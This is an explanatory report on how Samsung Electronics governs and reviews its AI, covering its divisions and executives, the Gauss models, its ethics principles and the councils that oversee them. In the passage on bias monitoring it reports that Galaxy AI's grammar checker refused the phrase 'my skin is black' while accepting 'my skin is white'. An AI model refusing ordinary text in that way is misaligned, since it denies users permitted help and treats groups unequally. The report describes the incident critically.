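# How Samsung Electronics reviews the ethics and safety of its AI

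## Which parts of Samsung Electronics build its AI, and who runs them?

Samsung Electronics is a South Korean manufacturer of phones, televisions, home appliances and computer chips. It develops its own family of generative AI models, named Gauss, and sells AI features in its phones, televisions and appliances. To review the ethics and safety of its AI internally, the company has published AI ethics principles, set up councils to oversee them and formed an AI Red Team, which attacks Samsung's own models to find their faults. In February 2025 it added a five-page AI Safety Framework, having accepted voluntary commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Most public information about this review system comes from Samsung, and little of it has outside confirmation.

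The organisation chart comes first because review depends partly on who works for whom. An engineer who finds a fault in a model is in a weak position if the only person to tell is the executive whose product launch depends on that model.

### Two divisions and their Businesses

Samsung's *A Journey Towards a Sustainable Future* (2026), the company's annual sustainability report, describes two divisions that operate independently. Device eXperience (DX) makes finished products, and Device Solutions (DS) makes semiconductors. Each division contains several Businesses, which are product units with their own heads. DX has five: Mobile eXperience (MX, the Galaxy phones), Visual Display (televisions), Digital Appliances, Networks, and Health & Medical Equipment. DS has Memory, System LSI (whose products include phone processors), and Foundry (which manufactures chips for outside clients).

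DX is the larger division by sales, with about 188 trillion won in 2025 against 130 trillion for DS. But DS earns more profit, and by late 2026 it earned nearly all of it. Samsung's third-quarter operating profit was 107.44 trillion won, of which semiconductors earned 106.5 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics names new heads of memory, mobile businesses* (2026). That leaves less than one trillion won for everything else, including phones. The memory boom also hurts DX, which has to buy memory for its phones. *삼성전자 DX의 체질전환…M&A로 성장, 프리미엄폰으로 수익* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, describes how rising component prices and a shrinking phone market are squeezing margins, and how a new group inside MX has the job of selling more expensive phones. Most of Samsung's consumer AI therefore comes from the division under the most pressure to sell.

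### Two CEOs, and the appointments of November 2026

Samsung has two chief executives. Young-Hyun Jun runs the DS division and Tae Moon Roh runs the DX division. As of March 2026, the board had three internal directors (Jun, Roh and Yong-Kwan Kim) and five independent directors, including the chair, Je-Yoon Shin.

The present arrangement dates from 21 November 2025, when Samsung made Roh head of DX and CEO alongside Jun. Roh had been acting head of the division since April, after the death of his predecessor, Jong-hee Han. Samsung told Korea JoongAng Daily (*Two heads better than one for Samsung as company restores dual-CEO structure*, 2025) that it was restoring the two-CEO structure "to strengthen the competitiveness of core businesses". *Appointment of New Chief Executive Officer* (2025), Samsung's formal notice to investors, followed a week later. It lists Roh as head of the MX Business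 since 2020, a post he kept. Jun likewise kept the Memory Business. For the next year, each CEO also directly managed one of the most important Businesses in his division.

That ended on 20 November 2026. *삼성전자 사장단 인사* (2026), Samsung's announcement of its yearly president-level appointments, names three executives whom Samsung promoted and three whose duties it changed. Jun gave up Memory and Roh gave up MX, but both remain CEOs and division heads. Roh also keeps the RX office, a robotics unit that Samsung created in July 2026 and placed directly under the CEO. *삼성전자, 대표 직속 '로봇 사업 조직' 신설* (김, 2026), in the Electronic Times, reports that Samsung created the office to gather robotics work from across the company.

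The posts that bear most on AI, and their holders after these changes, are as follows.

| Post | Holder | In post since |
|---|---|---|
| CEO and head of DX; head of the RX office | Tae Moon Roh | November 2025 as CEO; July 2026 for RX |
| Head of MX | Won-Joon Choi | November 2026 |
| Head of Visual Display | Won-jin Lee | Held the post in September 2026 |
| Chief technology officer of DX and head of Samsung Research | Janghyun Yoon | November 2025 |
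| CEO and head of DS | Young-Hyun Jun | May 2024 as division head |
| Head of Memory | Sang Joon Hwang | November 2026 |
| Head of System LSI | Sangyeun Cho | November 2026 |
| Chief technology officer of DS and head of the Semiconductor Research Institute | Jong Myeong Lee | November 2026 |

Samsung says it made the change so that the CEOs can spend their time on future lines of business, Jun on Foundry and Roh on robotics. Mint's *Samsung reshuffles top leadership for 2027* interprets the change as separating daily business management from wider corporate leadership, which seems right.

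The change at MX matters most for AI review. Until November 2026, Roh was head of the MX Business, head of the division and CEO, so a dispute about an AI feature on a Galaxy phone could go through all three levels without reaching a second person. Choi now runs the Business, but it is still part of Roh's division, so the change adds a level of management but no independent check. Choi also comes from inside MX, where he was chief operating officer and head of development. Samsung's announcement says the company expects him to lead innovation in foldable phones, wearables and on-device AI (AI that runs on the phone or appliance itself, not on a remote server).

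### Samsung Research and the other teams that build AI

Samsung Research, the central research organisation, develops the Gauss models. Despite the word "central", it serves the DX Division, the finished-products half of the company. Samsung's *R&D Center* page describes it as the advanced research hub of the Consumer Electronics Division and the IT & Mobile Communications Division, which Samsung merged to form DX. When Samsung (2025) named Janghyun Yoon head of Samsung Research, it also made him chief technology officer of the DX Division. Samsung Research has more than 10,000 researchers and developers in overseas centres, according to the same *R&D Center* page.

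Yoon led software platform and connected-device development at MX, then headed Samsung's venture investment company, and now directs technology strategy for all of DX, according to 동아일보 (the Dong-A Ilbo newspaper)'s *삼성전자, 2026년 사장단 인사… ‘DX 대표이사직 신설’ 투트랙 체제 가동* (2025). The newspaper expected him to tie future technologies such as AI and robotics more closely to the main product lines.

He still appears to hold both posts. *Samsung outlines AI, robotics vision at Silicon Valley forum* (Jo, 2026) lists him as DX's chief technology officer in September 2026, and he is not among the six people named in the November announcement, where a change to a president's duties would normally appear. He probably reports to Roh, the head of DX, since a division's chief technology officer ordinarily answers to its head. Samsung has not spelled out this reporting line in its appointments, but his titles are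 hard to read another way. If so, the people who build Gauss and the people who put AI into Galaxy phones answer to the same CEO, one or two levels up.

In the same month, Samsung Research abolished its laboratories and reorganised around groups, according to *三星成立直属 CTO 的健康 AI 研究小组，推动可穿戴设备创新*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays a report from Korea's Financial News. The groups include an Agentic AI Group under Gyeong-hun Lee, which works on software that breaks a user's goal into tasks and calls on other tools to carry them out, and a Physical AI Group under Chang-woo Han, which works on robots that perceive their surroundings and act on them. A new Health AI Group reports directly to the chief technology officer and does early research for products such as watches and rings. The work of all three groups raises harder safety questions than a model that drafts emails.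 For example, a wrong heart reading or a robot's wrong movement can injure someone.

Samsung also develops AI outside Samsung Research. 박 reports that a reorganisation that took effect on 1 December 2026 gave MX a Home AI team that answers directly to the head of the Business. SmartThings, Samsung's system for controlling household devices from a phone, already links refrigerators, washing machines, air conditioners and televisions. 박 reads the team's placement as a decision to make the phone the centre of AI in the home. So a team in the phone Business now makes some of the decisions about how AI behaves across a household, even when another Business makes the appliances.

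DS builds AI models for its own use. 곽 (2026) reports in the Seoul Shinmun article *삼성전자 반도체, 딥러닝·비전 AI 전문가 영입해 AX 가속화* that the division hired Bohyung Han, a computer vision specialist and professor at Seoul National University, to lead the development of AI models for semiconductor research. It also hired a former Meta engineering manager to prepare company data for immediate use by AI systems. DS plans to apply AI across chip design, processing and manufacturing. Consumers will never interact with these models, but they are still Samsung's AI, and DS develops them under its own CEO and chief technology officer, outside Yoon's organisation. A review process that covered only Samsung Research would miss them, which is one reason Samsung needs company-wide bodies such as the AI Strategy Team, which manages the AI Safety Framework.

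Samsung's research has faced commercial pressure before. Just after the appliance business posted its first loss in eight years, Moon reported in *Samsung R&D Focuses on Foundry Yield and Home Appliance Profitability* (Asia Economy) that the research organisation's goal had moved from long-term exploration to short-term profit.

### The Gauss models

Samsung announced Gauss in November 2023 as a set of three models, one each for language, computer code and images. It aimed the first generation at office work. A Yonhap news agency report in Eastern Mirror lists the tasks as composing emails, summarising documents and translating. So the first people exposed to Gauss's mistakes were mostly Samsung's own employees, who are more forgiving testers than phone buyers.

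Samsung unveiled the second generation, Gauss2, at its Korean developer conference on 21 November 2024. Asia Economy's *Smarter 'Gaus' Released... Samsung Electronics Unveils 2nd Generation Generative AI Model* (2024) explains that the main technical change is that Gauss2 is multimodal, meaning it handles language, code and images together, while the first generation handled them separately. Samsung (2024) describes it as an improved model, and it comes in three sizes.

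- Compact is the small version, which Samsung designed to run on a device and to make the most of that device's limited computing power.
- Balanced trades off performance, speed and efficiency, and Samsung means it for a wide range of tasks.
- Supreme is the most capable. Samsung built it on top of Balanced with a technique called Mixture of Experts, in which a model contains many specialised sub-networks and activates only a few of them for each input. The model can then be large without a matching rise in the cost of training and running it.

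The sizes matter for safety as well as speed. When a model runs on a server, Samsung can watch for abuse, add a filter or withdraw the model the same afternoon. Once the model is on millions of phones, Samsung has to ship an update and wait for people to install it, and it may never see the prompts that caused the problem. Faults in a Compact-type model are therefore harder to fix after release, which makes testing before release more important.

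According to The Korea Times (2024), Samsung said that Gauss2 Balanced and Supreme beat leading open-source models on key measures, including the quality of answers in several languages. The Samsung news site SamMobile (2024) adds that Gauss2 supports between 9 and 14 human languages and that Samsung says it is 1.5 to 3 times as fast as the first generation. These are Samsung's own figures, and open models have improved a great deal since the late-2024 ones it used for comparison. The figures measure quality and speed, and a model can do well on all of them and still give dangerous advice when someone asks for it in the right way.

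Kyung-whoon Cheun, who then led Samsung Research, said at the launch of Gauss2 that Samsung would apply the model to products in phases. SamMobile reported that Samsung intended to use it in phones, tablets, laptops and home appliances. It also reported that Samsung planned to personalise features for each user by combining the model with a knowledge graph, which stores facts and the links between them.

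### Samsung's models and Google's in Galaxy AI

Galaxy AI is Samsung's brand name for the AI features on its phones and tablets. Users can't tell from the name which company's model a feature uses, and some of the best-known features ran on Google's models when the Galaxy S24 launched in January 2024. Google Cloud announced at the time that its Gemini Pro model would provide summaries in Samsung's Notes, Voice Recorder and Keyboard apps, and that its Imagen 2 model would power generative photo editing in the Gallery app.

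Ten months later, SamMobile expected Gauss2 to make several Galaxy AI features faster and better: the assistants for notes, phone calls, chats and web browsing, the interpreter, the generative photo editor and the tool that turns a sketch into a picture. Two of these, the note-taking and photo-editing features, overlap with what Google had said it was supplying. SamMobile wrote of "when Galaxy AI features start using Gauss 2", so its article is not evidence that any of them switched. Samsung (2024) filed its December post on AI strategy under both "Gauss2" and "Hybrid AI", which is compatible with using a mixture of its own and outside models. But "hybrid AI" usually means splitting work between the device and remote servers, and an outside supplier's model can run in either place.

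How Samsung can review a model depends partly on who supplies it. Samsung chooses the training data for Gauss, can retrain the model when testers find a fault, and can record how it did both. With an outside model, Samsung can test the answers, filter them or decline to use the model, but it depends on the supplier to change the model itself and to disclose what went into it.

### Terms used in AI testing

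In red teaming, testers try to make a model produce something harmful, false or private, for instance by disguising a forbidden request as fiction. They report what worked so that the developers can fix the model.

A model card is a standard record of how developers built and tested a model. A data card is a similar record of what a dataset contains and where it came from. A team can complete both correctly even if the model should not be released.

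Sign-off is the decision that a model may be released or used, made by someone with the authority to refuse. A council that reads a test report and comments on it has reviewed the model, but if the head of a Business can release the model regardless of those comments, that person holds the sign-off.

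## What do Samsung's AI ethics principles ask of its staff?

Samsung expects every employee who develops or uses AI to follow three ethics principles: fairness, transparency and accountability. This means taking a course, following an internal guide, checking data for bias and documenting models on standard forms. Samsung has published the principles and a summary of these duties, but not the guide or the checklists, so outsiders can't tell how strict the rules are.

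Samsung established the principles in 2019, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Home Appliance Division Obtains Korea's First 'AI Management System Certification'*. Samsung's *AI Ethics*, an undated American web page, probably preserves an early version of them, because it describes employee training as something Samsung still planned to do. The three principles remain in use, and Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* also refers to them.

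Samsung's annual sustainability reports cover AI ethics unevenly. *삼성전자 지속가능경영보고서 2021* (2021) lists applying the AI ethics policy to AI services among the company's main activities. The contents page of *삼성전자 지속가능경영보고서 2024* (2024) lists no AI ethics chapter, although Samsung made ethics training compulsory that year. *삼성전자 지속가능경영보고서 2026* (2026) has a chapter on AI ethics but does not include it among the eight topics identified as most material to the company. Samsung kept the topics from its 2024 assessment because it saw no major change since then. Privacy and product safety are on the list, and parts of AI ethics would fit under either.

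### The promises and how firm they are

Samsung's *AI Ethics Principles*, an eight-page document that was online by November 2024, sets out the promises under each principle.

- Under fairness, Samsung supports human rights and diversity throughout the life of an AI system, commits itself not to spread or reinforce unfair bias, and endeavours to make its AI easy for everyone to use.
- Under transparency, it enables users to know that they are interacting with AI, supports explainable AI "to the extent technically feasible", and supports the protection of users' privacy.
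- Under accountability, it strives to fulfil the social responsibility of AI, to keep AI safe and secure, and to contribute to society through AI.

Samsung's firmest promise is to notify users that a product or service uses AI. Samsung does not qualify this promise with "strive" or "endeavour", and anyone who owns the product can check whether it is kept. The English sentence about AI posing as a person is garbled, but the Korean original, Samsung's *AI 윤리원칙*, clearly states that an AI system must not let users mistake it for a human.

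Samsung says just as directly that it will minimise bias, starting at the data collection stage, and that it collects the minimum of personal data. It is harder to hold Samsung to these promises because it decides what the minimum is.

The promise on explanation is weaker. Samsung "will try" to explain its AI as far as is feasible, and it decides what is feasible. The promise also seems to have narrowed over time. On the early American page, Samsung said users would be able to understand the AI's "decision or recommendation". In the later text, it promises to explain the AI's purpose, functions and limits. If a watch warns its owner about an irregular heartbeat, the owner could expect some account of why it flagged that reading under the older wording, but an explanation of what the feature is for and when it is unreliable under the newer one. The narrower promise is probably more honest,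 because developers still struggle to explain individual outputs of large generative models.

Translation made parts of the English text firmer than the Korean. In Korean, Samsung "strives" not to spread bias and to fulfil its social responsibilities, while in English it is "committed" to both. The Korean text also rules out only discrimination "without reasonable grounds", a phrase missing from the English. The omission may matter little, since "discrimination" in English usually implies an unfair distinction.

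The 2026 sustainability report drops most of the hedges. In it, Samsung promises to "ensure" that its AI systems are safe and secure, while its website in June 2026 still said only that the company "strives" to do so. The report's version is a short summary, so the website is the better guide to what Samsung thinks it has promised.

### The guide, the checklist and the cards

The implementation guide covers how employees should apply the principles when they design, develop, distribute and operate products that use AI. It therefore probably applies to product teams in the Businesses as well as the researchers who build Gauss.

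Samsung gives the most detail about its checklist for biased data. Staff use it to look for race, gender or age bias in the data that an AI system uses or generates. They discard any data with biased content, and Samsung says it then runs a feedback process so that nobody uses or generates the same biased data again.

Samsung calls this a "self-diagnosis" checklist, which suggests that the team responsible for the data also judges it. That team knows the data best, but it loses time and material whenever it discards data. Samsung has not explained what counts as biased, who settles disagreements, or whether anyone outside the team repeats the check.

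Discarding data also cannot correct bias that comes from missing data. For its Bespoke Jetbot AI robot vacuum cleaner, Samsung instead gradually added training data, for instance on more dog breeds, as it released the product in new regions, Asia Business Daily reports. The newspaper also applies the other two principles, transparency and accountability, to the vacuum. For transparency, only the user can check what objects the vacuum has recognised, and Samsung keeps that information for no more than 24 hours. A tester could check that limit, unlike most of the general principles. For accountability, Samsung encrypts stored personal information and restricts access to it.

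Samsung has created standard forms and guidelines for model cards and data cards. It does not say whether a team can release a model without a completed card, or whether anyone rejects a bad one. The cards are internal. The nearest public equivalent is Samsung (2026), a short summary of training data dated 1 January 2026. It lists the sources as publicly available data, licensed or purchased data, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. The summary excludes third-party generative AI, so it does not cover the data behind any Google model in Galaxy AI.

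Once a service is running, Samsung relies on monitoring and alert functions to catch bias before it becomes a serious violation. A Reddit user reported that Galaxy AI's spelling and grammar checker accepted the phrase "my skin is white" but refused "my skin is black" as possibly inappropriate. Staff at the technology site Android Authority tried both phrases and got the same results. The filter's designers presumably wanted to block racist text, but it refused an ordinary description of a Black person. Fairness monitoring ought to catch this sort of unequal treatment, but here a member of the public reported it, which gives some reason to doubt Samsung's monitoring. One failure doesn't show that Samsung has no working alerts, though, and Samsung may have fixed the fault quickly.

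### Mandatory training

Ethics training has been mandatory for all employees since 2024. Samsung says the training covers global trends in AI ethics and regulation, as well as the company's guidelines for employees. A separate course for in-house AI developers and experts began the same year, according to Samsung's Korean-language document.

Samsung has not published the length of the courses or said whether they end in a test. The compliance table in its 2026 Korean report has no line for AI ethics training. For general compliance training, Samsung counted 272,969 participants in 2025, up from 138,414 in 2024. Most of that rise is probably because Samsung began counting overseas employees in 2025. The totals also include people who took more than one course. Even if these figures include AI ethics training, outsiders cannot work out how many employees completed it.

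Compliance specialists get some further instruction. *삼성준법감시위원회, AI 시대 준법경영 대응 방안 논의* (황, 2026) describes a one-day workshop in November 2026 for about 80 people, including compliance officers from several Samsung companies. A professor from KAIST, a Korean university, spoke about misuse of AI tools and about controlling what information those tools can access. The workshop was for people who already work on compliance, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary engineer learns.

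### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Samsung's website now has a revised version of the 2024 document, split between a page of principles and *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*. Samsung last updated both on 26 June 2026. Much of the text is unchanged, including the passage on training, where Samsung still calls the course for experts "newly open". The main differences follow.

| Subject | 2024 document | Web pages of 26 June 2026 |
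|---|---|---|
| Model and data cards | "Monitoring" the writing of cards | "Providing guidelines" for preparing cards |
| Safety testing | "Verification" by an AI Red Team | "Diagnostics" and risk mitigation, "including an AI Red Team" |
| Research into bias | A "verification tool" | "Diagnostic tools" |
| Bias alerts | Alerts "will work to prevent" serious violations | Systems "will proactively intervene" |
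| Level of risk | "Appropriate risk" | "Appropriate risk prevention" |
| What the principles cover | Usually "the AI system" | Usually "AI" |
| Accessibility | Developing AI in line with company standards | Complying with company policy through a consultative body |
| Body that oversees AI ethics | AI Ethics Council | AI Governance Council |
| Outside work on standards | Two Korean forums, one of them on AI ethics | One Korean forum and an international standards committee |

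The change in the heading about the cards, from "monitoring" to "providing guidelines", looks the most serious, because only "monitoring" implies that someone checks whether teams write them. But the paragraph under the heading barely changed, and both versions describe forms and guidelines without mentioning monitoring. The Korean document has the same mismatch, so a translator didn't introduce it. Most likely, someone at Samsung noticed that the heading overstated what the paragraph described, and corrected the heading.

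The 2026 sustainability report complicates this explanation because it still lists "Monitor model card and data card generation". The report contains information from May 2026, so it isn't much older than the web page, if it is older at all. But the list also uses the old name, AI Ethics Council, even though the same page of the report introduces the AI Governance Council. Samsung probably copied the list from earlier material without revising it, in which case "monitor" is a leftover. Samsung may also monitor the cards and have left this off the website.

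The change from "verification" to "diagnostics" could also be a retreat. Verifying a model normally means checking it against a standard, which it can fail, while diagnosing it only means finding out what is wrong. A company might make this change to avoid claiming that its models had passed a test. However, Samsung's sustainability report still refers to a company-wide "AI Safety verification process".

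Other edits are harmless or make the principles stronger. The phrase "appropriate risk prevention" corrects a translation error, since the Korean text already referred to preventing risk. The new wording on bias alerts is stronger, though Samsung doesn't explain how the systems intervene.

None of this proves that employees now work differently. A company can rewrite a web page without changing its procedures, or the reverse. Two dated versions of the implementation guide would show whether their work has changed, but Samsung has published neither.

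### Bixby as an example

In its 2026 sustainability report, Samsung uses its voice assistant, Bixby, to show how it applies AI ethics to a product. The five-step process is meant to keep Bixby from fostering or reinforcing unfair bias.

1. Samsung sets a policy on sensitive words that takes account of each country's laws, social ethics and consumer sentiment.
2. It builds a database of such words, covering subjects such as religion, nationality, race, gender, crime and emergencies.
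3. It develops an engine that recognises the words, and updates the database periodically.
4. It verifies the engine by running searches for sensitive words.
5. While Bixby is in service, it detects problems with sensitive words and responds to them.

Samsung does not name a team, job title or committee responsible for any of these steps. The Bixby developers presumably do much of the work, but someone also has to decide what counts as sensitive in each country, which is as much a legal and political judgement as a technical one.

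None of the steps, as Samsung describes them, gives anyone the power to stop a feature. The fourth comes closest, since an engine that missed too many words would presumably go back for repair. But Samsung gives no pass mark and doesn't say that a release must wait for the result. The test also measures whether the engine finds the words, not whether Bixby's answers are fair. In the fifth step, "responding" could mean switching off a feature or adding a word to the database.

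The example also seems to describe an older kind of assistant. Samsung now presents Bixby as a device agent with a large language model at its core, able to combine several functions to complete multi-step requests. Such a model can give biased advice without using any listed word, for instance by suggesting different careers to men and women. Word lists can also block harmless sentences. They are harder to apply in Korean because particles and endings give each word many forms, all of which the recognition engine has to recognize. Samsung may well have other checks for the new Bixby, and it assigns bias, among other risks, to its AI Red Team, but the ethics chapter's worked example doesn't include them.

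The next chapter of the same report plainly describes a release check for product quality. Samsung evaluates performance, reliability, safety "and other factors" at each stage of development, and releases only products that meet all the criteria. A committee made up of the CEO, the chief financial officer, the chief technology officer and the heads of the Businesses examines quality risks in new models. Samsung has not said whether the "other factors" include biased or harmful answers from an AI feature. If they do, such answers could hold up a launch.

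## Which committees oversee AI, and to whom do they report?

Samsung's working body for AI ethics is the AI Governance Council, which brings together several departments. According to Samsung's website, the council reports the problems it finds to the AI Strategy Council, which the CEO chairs. But according to the company's 2026 sustainability report, it reports them to the Sustainability Committee, which consists of the board's independent directors. The committee's published agendas run to November 2025 and contain no item on AI.

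### The five bodies

| Body | Known members | Chair or head | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Council | AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research, Compliance Team, probably others | Not public | AI Strategy Council or Sustainability Committee, depending on the text |
| AI Strategy Team | A permanent unit; staff not public | Not public | Not public, but it runs the AI Strategy Council |
| AI Strategy Groups | Units inside each Business | Not public | Not public, but they work with the AI Strategy Team |
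| AI Strategy Council | Not public, apart from the chair | "The CEO" | Not public |
| Sustainability Committee | All five independent directors | Jun-Sung Kim | Board of Directors |

The AI Governance Council is the closest of these bodies to the developers. Samsung says on its website that it formed the council to operate its own inspection process, and that the council provides support, education and oversight for AI development. In its sustainability report, Samsung (2026) adds that the council sets up development processes based on the ethics principles, and supports and oversees developers by distributing tools and guides. Guides help developers who want to follow the principles, but the council can't find out who ignores the guides just by distributing them. It could find out through inspections, but Samsung doesn't describe what the council inspects or how often.

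Samsung discloses less about its AI Governance Council than about comparable committees. It has not disclosed whether the council has a chair, a meeting schedule or the power to make decisions. By contrast, Samsung says that its chief privacy officer leads the Privacy Steering Committee, which decides on privacy policies and safeguards, and that its chief information security officer leads an Information Security Committee that meets every month. The Quality Innovation Committee, which examines quality risks in new products, also meets monthly, and the Korean edition of the report lists its members, secretary and standard agenda.

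The AI Strategy Team has the broadest role. It plans AI strategy and governance, checks whether the rest of the company carries out those plans, tracks foreign regulations and standards, and runs a risk management system with the Compliance Team. It also takes part in the AI Governance Council and runs the AI Strategy Council, one of which reports to the other. Whoever runs a committee usually prepares its agenda, so this team probably has a large say in which AI problems the CEO hears about.

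The AI Strategy Groups connect the AI Strategy Team to the product units. Samsung says only that the team "collaborates" with the groups, which suggests that they report to the heads of their Businesses, not to the team. If Samsung means "each Business" literally, Memory, System LSI and Foundry also have groups, and the team has contacts in the chip division, which develops AI models outside Samsung Research.

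Samsung publishes almost nothing about the AI Strategy Council. Its English name is "Council" in the report and "Committee" on the website, but the two are almost certainly the same body, since the CEO chairs both. In Korean, Samsung calls it a *hyeobuiche*, roughly a consultative body, but it uses the same word for the Privacy Steering Committee, which makes decisions, so the name doesn't establish that the council only gives advice.

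The Sustainability Committee is the only one of the five with published members and rules. Samsung created it in July 2021 by expanding the board's Governance Committee. According to *Sustainability Committee*, a page on Samsung's investor site, the committee must meet at least once every half year and passes resolutions by majority vote. Besides Kim, its members are Je-Yoon Shin, Eunnyeong Heo, Hye-Kyung Cho and Hyuk-Jae Lee. Both CEOs are internal directors, so neither has a vote. The committee's responsibilities include sustainability strategy, the sustainability report and policy on returning money to shareholders. Samsung does not mention AI among them, although AI could come under sustainability or a general clause covering other significant matters.

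*Corporate Governance*, an undated page on Samsung's sustainability site, says the company restricts the appointment of people as independent directors if they take part in running its business, are among its largest shareholders, have a vested interest in the company, or worked for it in the previous two years. It also says Samsung chooses independent directors for expertise in fields that include AI. So the committee is the body in this structure best placed to hear a complaint about management.

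AI problems could also reach the board through the Compliance Team, though Samsung doesn't mention this route in its chapter on AI ethics. The head of the team attends every board meeting and reports important matters to the directors, according to the Korean report. Since the team takes part in the AI Governance Council, its head could raise an AI problem with the board directly. But there is little sign that AI is a priority for the team. Samsung's list of the team's main checks in 2025 includes trade secrets, product liability, personal data systems, export controls and "dark patterns" (website designs that trick buyers), but not AI.

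### Which CEO chairs the AI Strategy Council?

Samsung says "the CEO" chairs the AI Strategy Council, but it has had two CEOs since November 2025, Tae Moon Roh and Young-Hyun Jun, and both signed the opening letter of the 2026 report. The Korean text is also ambiguous. Its term for CEO, *daepyo-isa*, could mean either man or both, because Korean nouns don't need a plural ending.

Samsung also says that "the CEO" chairs its Quality Innovation Committee. In English, it describes this committee as the highest decision-making body on quality in the whole company, but the same passage in Korean opens with the DX Division, so the CEO in question is presumably Roh, who runs DX. Samsung can evidently use "the CEO" to mean the head of one division.

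The AI Strategy Council's subject matter also suggests that Roh chairs it, since Samsung Research and Samsung's consumer AI products both come under DX. But the council deals with groups in every Business, which would include Jun's. Jun was also the only CEO for part of 2025, and he alone signed that year's sustainability report. If the council already existed then, he probably chaired it and may still.

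Roh seems the likelier chair today, but the evidence is thin, and the two men could share the job.

### From AI Ethics Council to AI Governance Council

As well as renaming the council on its website, Samsung changed who hears its important issues.

| Text | Name of the working council | Who hears its important issues |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics document, online by November 2024 | AI Ethics Council | Sustainability Committee |
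| 2025 sustainability report | No AI council in the governance chart | Not in the chart |
| Web page of 26 June 2026 | AI Governance Council | AI Strategy Council |
| 2026 sustainability report, English | Both names | Sustainability Committee |
| 2026 sustainability report, Korean | AI Governance Council | Sustainability Committee |

In the 2024 document, Samsung named Samsung Research and the Compliance Team as participants. By June 2026, its list also included the AI Strategy Team. Both lists begin with "such as", so they may be incomplete, and the team could have been a member from the start. It may also have joined in between, which would fit with a move towards the CEO's council that the team runs.

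The website edit looks deliberate. In 2024, Samsung wrote that the board's committee received and discussed the council's important issues. In 2026, it kept most of that sentence but replaced the board's committee with the CEO's body. If Samsung had only wanted to describe an additional reporting route, it would more naturally have added the new body and kept the old one.

The 2025 sustainability report is of limited help in dating the change. It has no chapter on AI ethics (Samsung, 2025). Its governance chart lists four councils for social matters, covering labour and human rights, privacy, security and product quality, but omits the AI Ethics Council, which existed by then. A council's absence from the chart therefore doesn't show that it was inactive. The undated *Corporate Governance* page lists the same four social councils followed by "etc.", which could include an AI council.

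Samsung gave the AI Governance Council a formal place in its sustainability structure between its 2025 and 2026 reports. It added the council and a new committee on supply chains to the row of social councils, and removed the Labor and Human Rights Council. The change in reporting line could have come at any time between November 2024 and June 2026. No document gives the date, but it seems more likely to have come after the 2025 report, because that is when Samsung was rewriting its other descriptions of AI governance.

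### Leftover wording or two routes?

The web page and the 2026 sustainability report date from about the same time, so the report could describe an old arrangement and the web page its replacement if whoever prepared the report copied an out-of-date sentence.

The English report gives some grounds for thinking so. Samsung introduces the AI Governance Council but ends the same paragraph by saying that key issues from the "AI Ethics Council" go to the Sustainability Committee. The page's list of ethics measures also uses the old name. The page links to the 2024 document as the operating guide for the ethics principles, so the old text was available when the chapter was prepared.

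But the Korean report uses the new name in both places, so the old name is an error in the English edition, probably because a translator reused earlier wording. Samsung's English names for these bodies are unreliable in general. For example, the 2024 document calls the Sustainability Committee the "Sustainable Management Committee". Translation does not explain the difference in the reporting line, however, because the AI Governance Council's main issues also go to the Sustainability Committee in the Korean report. Whoever wrote or checked the council's new name in that sentence left the board's committee as the recipient.

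Other parts of the chapter also suggest that the reference to the board is not simply left over from an earlier version. The chapter opens by saying that the Sustainability Committee and the AI Strategy Council jointly lead the oversight of AI governance and ethics. Samsung therefore knew about the CEO's council when it wrote that the issues go to the board. It also had to revise the governance chart to add the AI Governance Council, which it placed beneath the board and its committee.

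The AI Governance Council could report both to the board and to senior management, as Samsung's Privacy Steering Committee and Information Security Committee each do with major issues. The website would then describe one route and the report the other. This is the better reading of the texts, but it does not explain why Samsung removed the more reassuring route from the page that most people would read.

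Another possibility is that the AI Governance Council reports to the CEO's council, which then decides what to pass on to the directors. That would fit both texts. Samsung has neither described nor ruled out such an arrangement.

AI issues probably don't have to go through the Division Heads to reach the board, although the governance chart raises that possibility. The chart places two management councils, one for each division, led by the Division Heads, between the board and the specialist councils. The DX council, called the Sustainability Council, includes the heads of the Businesses and met twice in 2025, in February and September. Samsung says matters discussed in the management councils go to the board and the Sustainability Committee "as needed". If AI issues had to go through these councils, an issue with a DX product would have to get past Roh's council before any independent director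 heard of it. But the privacy and security committees, which Samsung says report to the board, are in the same bottom row of the chart as the AI Governance Council, so being in that row evidently doesn't force a council to go through the Division Heads.

### What the Sustainability Committee has discussed

The Sustainability Committee's agendas are the only published way to check whether AI issues reach the board's committee. Samsung lists agendas from 2013 onward, including those of the two earlier committees that the Sustainability Committee replaced. No agenda item mentions AI. The following table shows the six meetings from October 2024 to November 2025, when, under the 2024 document, AI issues were to go to the committee.

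| Date | Items on the agenda |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2024 | Investor relations; EU sustainability reporting rules; EU supply chain rules; occupational safety and health |
| 24 January 2025 | Investor relations; plans for the 2025 sustainability report; Quality Innovation Committee |
| 29 April 2025 | Choice of the committee's head; health and safety goals; disclosure rules worldwide; climate scenarios; investor relations |
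| 30 July 2025 | Investor relations; stakeholder engagement; a data platform for environmental, social and governance information |
| 28 October 2025 | Trends in activism; investor relations; environmental strategy; requests about the DX carbon target |
| 26 November 2025 | Shareholder returns |

Samsung published its AI Safety Framework in February 2025, between the January and April meetings, and it appears on neither agenda. The closest item to AI ethics in earlier years is a July 2023 report on accessibility, which Samsung pursues across all its products, not only in AI.

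The AI Ethics Council probably did not report regularly to the directors, because the committee's agendas name other such bodies but not this one. The Quality Innovation Committee was an item in January 2025. After Samsung set up a Corporate Social Responsibility Risk Management Council in July 2016, seven agendas up to April 2018 included a report from it, usually once a quarter. Agenda titles are short, however, so a discussion of AI could have taken place under a heading such as "stakeholder engagement".

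The list's entries for July and October 2024 are identical, which looks like a copying error, so the agenda for one of those meetings may be wrong. The October meeting is the one closest to the date by which the 2024 document was online. The AI Ethics Council may also have had nothing important enough to report, or it may have sent the directors written updates outside a meeting. Samsung has not said how it decides whether an issue is important.

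The page has a larger gap after November 2025. It shows no meetings in 2026, even though Samsung has updated the list of members to the five directors who remained in March 2026 and the committee's rules require at least one meeting every half year. So readers can't use the agendas to check the arrangement that Samsung described in June 2026. The committee may well have considered plans for the 2026 report, which contains a chapter on AI ethics, as it did for earlier editions. But approving plans for a report would be much weaker oversight than hearing about a model that had failed a safety test.

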